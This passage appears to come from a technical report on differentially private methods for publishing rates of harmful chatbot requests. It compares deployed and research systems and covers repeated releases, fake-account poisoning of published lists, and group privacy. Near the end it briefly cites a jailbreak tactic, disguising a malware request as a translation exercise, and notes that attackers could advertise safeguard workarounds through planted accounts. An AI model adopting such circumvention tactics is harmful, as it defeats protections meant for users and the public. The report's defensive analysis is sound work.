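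The groups come from the conversations, while the keyword counts in step 4 use a list of about 200 keywords fixed before the count. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of making this list. One takes keywords from public chats. Two take keywords from the private conversations and use a noisy threshold to remove the rare ones, much like the 2009 method. The fourth starts with the public list and adds private keywords that pass a threshold.

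When a language model suggests the private keywords, several thousand pass the threshold. In a separate request, a language model then cuts them to about 200, with instructions to favour common, diverse and representative words. A keyword for a rare harm could easily pass the threshold and still be dropped at this step.

The formal guarantee does not need the threshold on group sizes in step 3, because the noisy centres are already safe to publish and so the groups work like a fixed list. An empty group can pass the threshold by chance, and the system then gives it random keywords. Readers could then see a description of a topic nobody had discussed, which the 2009 method never produces.

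### What Urania loses as privacy tightens

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its summaries with those of a simplified version of Clio that adds no noise. Topic coverage in the table is the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also captured. The total ε is the sum of the values for clustering, group sizes, keyword counts and making the keyword list.

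| Total ε | Topic coverage | Share of comparisons in which a model judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.907 | Not tested |
| 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting has a total ε of 5, and a setting of ε = 1 would probably have removed more groups.

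From the first setting with noise to the second, the number of groups fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. With more noise, the clustering finds fewer usable centres and puts many centres far from any conversation.

These losses hardly affected the model judges' choices. Each judge read a conversation and its two summaries, then chose the better summary. Across all settings and keyword lists, the judges chose Urania's summary 62% to 70% of the time. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, suggest that general, frequent keywords can make summaries more concise and focused.

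But a judge that reviews one conversation at a time cannot detect that a topic has disappeared from the full list. It will also rarely receive a conversation about a rare topic. If 20 conversations in a million involve a particular harm, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including any of them.

Judges may also mistake a vague summary for a comprehensive one. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The system without noise put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was missing from its keyword list. Liu and colleagues think human judges might notice such lost detail more easily. A model that scored each summary separately gave both systems averages below 1.4 out of 5, so the judges were mostly choosing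 between two poor summaries.

Another of their measures compares each Urania summary with the most similar summary from the system without noise. It misses lost topics for a different reason. A lost topic has no Urania summary to compare, so it cannot lower the average similarity, which stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 and was highest at the strictest privacy setting. Topic coverage is more useful for a list of rare harms.

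Urania's privacy proof is a better reason to trust it than its test results, which are weak evidence that it leaks less in practice. In a test with 100 invented conversations, an attacker tried to tell from the summaries whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the system without noise, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Knop and Liu take this as evidence of significantly stronger protection. But with 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

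### One conversation or one user

The proof covers only a single conversation, so it sets no fixed limit on one user's influence. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, explains that a user with many conversations can affect both the clustering and the counts in several groups. Knop and Liu write that Urania selects only keywords common to multiple users, but one person with 300 conversations about the same subject could also make a keyword frequent.

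Razeghi's alternative, DP-SPIN, can protect all of a user's texts together. It starts from a fixed public list of concepts, adds up how much each user's texts relate to each concept, and scales the user's total down if it exceeds a cap. It then adds noise and publishes only the highest-scoring concepts. The cap sets a clear limit on each user's influence, but a harm missing from the list can never appear, and a rare harm on the list would probably not score high enough to be published. Razeghi tested the user-level version on Amazon and Yelp reviews rather than chat logs.

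Google has since used Urania on its own users' conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They sorted the conversations into 831 clusters, with titles such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". Together, the published statistics satisfy differential privacy with an ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero, again for a single conversation.

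With an ε of 0.04, one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%. Random sampling helps make such a small value possible. If Google had sampled one conversation in 1,000, for example, an ε of 3.7 within the sample would give all conversations an ε of about 0.04, provided the sample stayed secret. For a user with 100 conversations, the overall ε could still be as high as 4.

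Tucker-Ray and colleagues also removed clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 2.1 million, a topic that makes up 1 in 42,000 conversations could still remain. The study covered five subjects, including marketing, education and architecture, and left out conversations that fitted none of them. It did not look for misuse. It counted text requests but did not examine the images that Gemini produced.

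The researchers could not check the labels by reading the conversations, because their privacy rules forbade it. An AI company that published rates of harmful requests under similar rules would have the same difficulty.

### Replacing clusters with keywords

A newer Google system is closer to the 2009 method. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with a list of keywords selected by noisy counts. A language model first gives each conversation a few free-form keywords. The system adds noise to the number of conversations with each keyword and drops keywords whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. A language model then groups the remaining keywords into topics and sorts the conversations into them. The system repeats the process within each topic to find subtopics. It can also publish noisy topic sizes.

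Every additional level uses part of the total ε. Suppose a company sets ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, uses two levels and allows five keywords per conversation. If it splits ε equally between the levels, and then equally between keywords and topic sizes within each level, choosing keywords at each level gets ε = 0.25. A keyword would then need about 310 conversations to reach the threshold.

If no keyword passes the threshold, the language model proposes topics from its general knowledge. These topics work like a fixed list, so a rare harm could appear among them even if its own keyword fell below the threshold, provided the model proposes it. A harm can also be listed when nobody asked about it, so readers have to check the noisy count for evidence of requests.

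Cohen and colleagues tested CALLIOPE on six public text collections, including banking questions and film reviews. At strict privacy settings, Urania could not produce a reasonable number of clusters, while CALLIOPE's results became coarser but stayed coherent. Processing a collection of about a million short texts cost about $175 with CALLIOPE and $40 with Urania. CALLIOPE's privacy guarantee covers one document, and Cohen and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work.

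In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to recover categories that a threshold removes. They first collect categories from the conversations and drop those below a noisy threshold. A language model then uses the surviving categories to suggest others that seem to be missing, and the system sorts the leftover conversations into the combined list.

Chen and colleagues measured what share of factual questions about WildChat an AI agent could answer from each system's output. At ε = 1, the agent answered 6% correctly with Urania, 35% with a fixed list, 45% with a list selected from the data using a threshold, and 63% with SHIP.

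In another test, on invented chats at ε = 10, the agent wrote reports from the threshold method's output. About 72% of the statements in these reports were correct, but they covered only 37% of the findings in the full data.

These tests favour SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it for such questions and gave the answer key the same three-level structure as SHIP's categories. SHIP can recover a suppressed harm only if a language model suggests it, so the most surprising harms would still need to pass the threshold to be published.

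### Labelling recordings inside protected hardware

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google learns what people use the app for without its staff reading any transcripts. Phones encrypt and upload some transcripts from users who have agreed to help improve the app. Inside protected hardware, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, labels each transcript with a topic, such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The system counts the topics and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware.

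The published example chart has a user-level ε of 1. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that the system resets the language model after each upload. Each upload's labels therefore cannot depend on anybody else's data, and developers can change the question they ask the model without weakening the privacy guarantee. Even if they asked whether a transcript mentioned a particular person, they would see only a noisy total.

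The system can use a fixed list of labels or take labels from the data. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives ε = 1 for "label discovery" in the Recorder, and uses "alien encounter" as an example of a label that the system might have to withhold. It puts the largest batches at roughly 100,000 inputs. With one label per upload and the same ε and δ as in the standing example, a label would need about 26 uploads, or 1 in 3,800 of such a batch, to be very likely to appear.

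Developers may not know how many labels a typical upload has, which makes it hard to choose a cap. The system can estimate a cap from a random sample of the uploads, and it then leaves that sample out of the counts. By default, the target is a cap that about 83% of uploads do not exceed.

This estimate also needs noise. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who mixes Alice's upload with 99 invented ones, 82 with one label and 17 with two. If the system set the cap at exactly the 83rd-lowest number of labels, the cap would be 1 if Alice had one label and 2 if she had two. The attacker could then tell from the cap whether Alice had a second, embarrassing label.

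The system's "user-level" guarantee currently protects each upload separately, according to Cheu and colleagues. A phone that uploads once a week has ε = 1 for that week, but one that uploads every day could have a total ε of 7 over the same period. Google plans to group uploads from the same user before counting, so the total would no longer depend on the upload schedule.

### Measuring safety classifiers on phones

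Of Google's deployed systems, the closest to a safety measurement is one that measures how well the classifiers in Android SafetyCore work. SafetyCore is a service that helps protect people from unwanted content. Its classifiers run on users' phones, so Google cannot check their results by looking at the content. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a way to measure the classifiers' performance across many phones without collecting that content.

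Each phone sends one encrypted message. The server adds the messages while they are encrypted, and small groups of phones help decrypt only the total, with noise added. This happens inside protected hardware, but the encryption would still hide each phone's data if the hardware failed.

Gascón and Raykova want to measure the classifiers' true-positive rate, the share of real threats they catch. An AI company needs the same kind of figure to correct its counts of harmful requests. But Gascón and Raykova do not explain how a phone could know about a threat its classifier missed. They also give no values for ε or δ. They describe some of the work with SafetyCore as under way and some as planned.

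Once fully in use, the system will show Google's engineers how well existing classifiers work, but it will not show the public which threats people encounter or reveal kinds of harm that the classifiers were not built to recognise.

### How close the systems come

| System | Unit protected | Source of labels | Noisy threshold | Could a rare harm appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard (in use) | One phone for one week | Words people typed | Yes | Only as a new word that enough people type |
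| Urania (used on Gemini image chats) | One conversation | Groups from the log, keywords from a fixed list or the log | Yes, for group sizes and for keywords from the log | Unlikely, because small groups vanish and keywords are general |
| DP-SPIN (tested) | One text or one user | Fixed public list | No | Unlikely, because only the leading concepts appear |
| CALLIOPE (tested) | One document | Keywords from the log, topics written by a model | Yes, for keywords | Yes, if its keyword passes or the model suggests it |
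| SHIP (tested) | One text record | The log and a model's suggestions | Yes, for labels from the log | Yes, if its label passes or the model suggests it |
| Recorder (in use) | One upload | Fixed list or the log | Yes, for labels from the log | Yes, if developers ask about harms and enough uploads share the label |
| SafetyCore (partly in use) | Not stated | Fixed measurements | None described | No, it measures known classifiers |

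The Recorder system needs the fewest changes to publish rates of harmful requests. Its developers could ask the language model to name the type of harmful request in a chat instead of the topic of a recording. They would also have to combine each user's uploads for the period, count one label per user and release the results to the public.

An AI company could add the noise and threshold, which protect users from people who read the results, with ordinary software instead of the protected hardware. The hardware keeps private text from the company that runs the servers, but companies that offer chatbots usually have the conversations on their own servers already. Users, who already trust the company with their conversations, would also have to trust it to run the method correctly.

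## What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee in the running example covers one user in one list. A company that reports on misuse would probably publish many lists, and some accounts in its log may be fake. A list can also harm people without revealing what any one of them did.

### Privacy loss from repeated lists

When a company publishes every week, each user's privacy losses add up. Suppose it uses the settings of the standing example but publishes the noisy counts that passed the threshold, so each list has ε = 1. After 52 weeks, the total ε could be 52 and the total δ about 5 × 10⁻⁹. This δ is still tiny, but e⁵² is about 4 × 10²², so ε no longer sets a useful limit. If the company drew fresh noise for the published counts, the total ε would be 104.

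Only a user with a harmful label in every week reaches this total. For someone who made harmful requests in only three weeks, ε is 3, because the other 49 lists do not depend on that person.

If a person's behaviour stays the same from week to week, a reader can infer it more accurately by averaging the noisy counts. Suppose the rower's coach knows that exactly 40 other people make a certain request every week, and wants to know whether the rower does too. The coach's best guess would be right about 70% of the time with one noisy count, and more than 99% of the time with the average of 52 weekly counts.

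To keep the total for a whole year at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the company has to add more noise to each list. The year's weekly lists work like one long list with a separate entry for each harm in each week, to which a user can contribute 52 items. The earlier formulas for several labels per user therefore give the thresholds:

| Lists per year | Threshold with Laplace noise | Threshold with Gaussian noise |
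|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 40 |
| 4 | 96 | 81 |
| 12 | 299 | 142 |
| 52 | 1,368 | 304 |

Longer periods also collect more users under each label, which further helps rare harms appear in the list. A harm with ten new users a week would easily appear in a yearly list but fall far short of the 300 users needed in a weekly one.

Simple addition assumes the worst case in every list. Rogers recommends a tighter form of accounting called concentrated differential privacy. It gives each release with privacy loss ε a value ρ = ε²/2, adds up these values, and converts the sum back into a total ε of

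ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ′)),

where δ′ is a small addition to δ. For 1,000 releases with ε = 0.05 each and δ′ = 10⁻¹⁰, the total is about 12 instead of 50. But for 52 lists with ε = 1 each, the formula gives about 75, which is worse than the 52 from simple addition. This accounting helps most when there are many releases with small losses, or when the noise is Gaussian.

For rare harms, the company can do better by counting each user only once a year, under their first harmful label. Each user then affects only one weekly list, so the whole year has the same ε, δ and threshold as a single list. But someone who asks for a phishing email in January no longer counts when they ask about something rarer in June. Counts would also tend to fall during the year as more users had already been counted, and readers could mistake this for an improvement.

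The company could also publish weekly running totals, so that a harm with five new users a week would eventually appear. If it drew independent noise for each total, a user counted in the first week of the year would affect all 52 totals. *Differentially Private Histograms under Continual Observation* (Rivera Cardoso and Rogers, 2021) adapts a more efficient method to labels that nobody knows in advance. The method adds noise to subtotals for blocks of one, two, four, eight or more weeks, and builds each running total from a few of them. The total after ten weeks, for example, combines the first eight weeks with the next two. Over a year, each user affects at most six blocks.

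For weekly totals, the method lowers the threshold only slightly. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the year, Rogers's formula gives a threshold of about 270 users, compared with about 300 for independent Gaussian noise. For daily totals, the thresholds are about 415 and 834, respectively. The method protects only a single event, but that event is a user's whole contribution if the company counts each user once a year.

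Google has built a version that protects all of a user's contributions and applied it to Google Shopping and Google Trends. In *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale*, Zhang, Doroshenko and colleagues (2023) compared it with simpler approaches, such as repeating a method designed for one release. At ε = 6, Google's version kept up to 65 times as many items as they did and reduced errors by up to 94%. In *A Fast Gaussian Mechanism under Continual Observation, with Applications*, Pagh and Sejer (2026) replace the threshold with a compact noisy table that gives unbiased estimates. Like Balcer and Vadhan's formula, this table is useful only to readers who already know which label to look up.

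A company might release the same data more than once, for example by publishing a rough list with ε = 0.5 and giving a regulator a more accurate one with ε = 1. If it draws the noise for each list independently, the total ε for somebody who sees both is 1.5. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues, 2025) shows how to coordinate the noise so that the total is only 1, whichever list comes first. The method covers histograms with a threshold, but it has to simulate noise for labels with a count of zero, because the 2009 shortcut of skipping them does not fit the paper's general theorem. It also does not reduce the privacy loss from weekly lists, since each week brings new data.

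Some publishers promise a fixed ε only for each period. The Wikipedia page-view data, for example, protects each user's activity on each day separately. Adeleye and colleagues acknowledge that if someone regularly visited the same page over a long time, for instance from several devices, the habit could show up in the data. An AI company that makes a similar weekly promise should also publish the total ε for a year.

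### Fake accounts that put entries on the list

Korolova and colleagues point out that their method assumes honest users. An attacker who knows the settings can open K + 5b accounts and enter someone's credit card number from each. The search engine would then almost certainly publish the number. They leave this problem to future work.

In the running example, 29 accounts would be enough for a label to be published 99.8% of the time. The 2009 setting, with K = 140 and b = 8.69, requires 184 accounts if each enters the query once. The original method counts repeated queries, so ten accounts would be enough if each entered the query 20 times.

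Differential privacy still holds under this attack, because the attacker already knows the text and learns nothing about other users. The harm comes from the company publishing that text. If a language model writes the labels freely, an attacker could get a named person's address, or an accusation against them, onto the list. The attacker could also use the list to advertise a way around the model's safeguards.

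A fixed vocabulary stops attackers from choosing the text, but they can still create false reports of a harm. Someone trying to alarm the public could use 29 accounts to ask about poisoning a reservoir. On a fixed list without a threshold, even ten accounts would produce a count of about 10. Fake accounts matter less for common harms, since 29 more users would raise a count of 412 phishing requests by only 7%.

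Attackers could plant conversations to make a topic look larger than it is. Anthropic treats this as a threat to research integrity rather than to privacy. Keeping its study dates secret makes the attack harder, but a company that published every week would lose this defence, because attackers would know that every week's conversations were included.

Raising the threshold would not help much either, because it hides real users as readily as fake ones. Account checks are more useful because they make it harder to get fake accounts counted. The company could count only accounts that are at least a month old and have a verified phone number or a payment record, though this would also leave out some real people.

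Like the labels, each check has to depend only on the account's own data. Suppose the company excludes any group of 30 or more accounts that share an internet connection. If one person joins a group of 29, the rule also removes the other 29 from the counts, a change too large for the noise to hide. A company that bans networks of fake accounts in this way should say that its formal guarantee does not cover the effects of those bans.

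### Groups and communities

The guarantee becomes weaker for people who act alike. If k people join or leave the log together, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and δ grows to

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

*Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (2026) describes this rule, called group privacy, as a measure of how much results can differ when two datasets differ in several entries.

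Suppose eight rowers on one squad all ask how to conceal weight loss from a team doctor. With ε = 1, the factor for the group is e⁸, or about 3,000. If nobody else has this label, the threshold still protects them, because a label with eight users has about a one in nine million chance of appearing. But if 40 other people have it, the rowers raise the count from 40 to 48. A coach who knew about the other 40 could easily see the difference, since the noise is usually within 3.

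No setting can hide every group and still show rare harms. A label with 26 users appears 97% of the time, and when it does, it reveals what those 26 people did as a group. Hiding every group of 26 would also keep the public from learning about a harm that only 26 people had asked about.

A true finding can also hurt people who contributed nothing to it. Suppose a company publishes separate lists for each language, and 26 of the 2,000 users who write in a minority language (1.3%) ask how to avoid border checks, compared with 0.05% of all users. A border officer might then treat every speaker of the language as 26 times as suspicious as other people. Removing one user from the log would hardly change the list, so staying away from the model would not protect any individual from this harm.

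The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, faced this problem with its page views by country. Adeleye and colleagues explain that the data can reveal the activity of a language minority within a country. This could help the foundation support the group, but could also help a government persecute it. The foundation chose cautious privacy settings, used a threshold, and withheld data for countries it considered potentially dangerous for journalists or internet freedom.

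Anthropic's definition of a privacy harm also covers small, recognisable groups, such as a local religious congregation, but not findings about large anonymous groups, such as the fact that some users are looking for jobs.

An AI company could publish sensitive labels only for the whole world, or only for countries and languages with many users. It should make this choice before it sees the counts and base it on public information. If it withheld a country's list because it had found something sensitive there, the missing list would reveal something about the log. Leaving out countries would also mean that outsiders learn less about misuse in places where it may be especially serious.

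### Entries that could help people misuse the model

A list of harmful requests may give readers ideas. Most short labels, such as "writing phishing emails", reveal little that people don't already know. An entry such as "instructions for tampering with a medical device, answered" is riskier because it shows that the model has helped with such a request and may do so again.

In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic shared most of the findings about misuse because it thought the public should know about them. The exceptions were clusters that explained how users had got around its safeguards, as opposed to what they were trying to do. Anthropic's appendix gives the shares that staff altered or removed after reviewing the clusters for safety, privacy and quality:

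| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The affected clusters were larger than average in all three studies, and more than twice the average size in the Stanford study. The Oxford figures leave out one question, whose answers Anthropic removed because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic gave the researchers a brief reason for each change, but the percentages alone do not show how many changes concerned safeguards.

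Anthropic's distinction seems reasonable for a list of harms. An imitator learns almost nothing from the label "writing malware" but could try the method described in "getting malware by disguising the request as a translation exercise." The company could replace the second label with "getting around safeguards" and still publish its count.

When staff remove entries by hand, in addition to those the threshold removes, readers cannot calculate the effect from K and b. Suppose staff remove an entry with 4,000 users without saying so. A reader who applied the usual upper limit for missing entries would conclude that the harm probably had no more than 26 users. Anyone who subtracted the published counts from the total would also mistake the 4,000 for users with many different rare labels.

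The company can prevent this by stating how many entries it withheld, why it withheld them and their total number of users, such as "three entries withheld because they described ways around safeguards, about 4,200 users". Adding up noisy counts it has already drawn causes no further privacy loss. Removing entries causes none either, if staff look only at the labels and noisy counts. If they read the conversations before deciding, their choices depend on private data, and the noise does not mask that dependence.

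Readers also have to trust the company's motives, because a list of unsafe answers reveals its model's failures. Korolova and colleagues noted a similar problem for search engines, whose published logs would show where their results were poor or included adult content by mistake. In Anthropic's pilot, its own Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what to share. An outside reviewer who could see the withheld entries could check whether the company had removed them to protect itself rather than the public.
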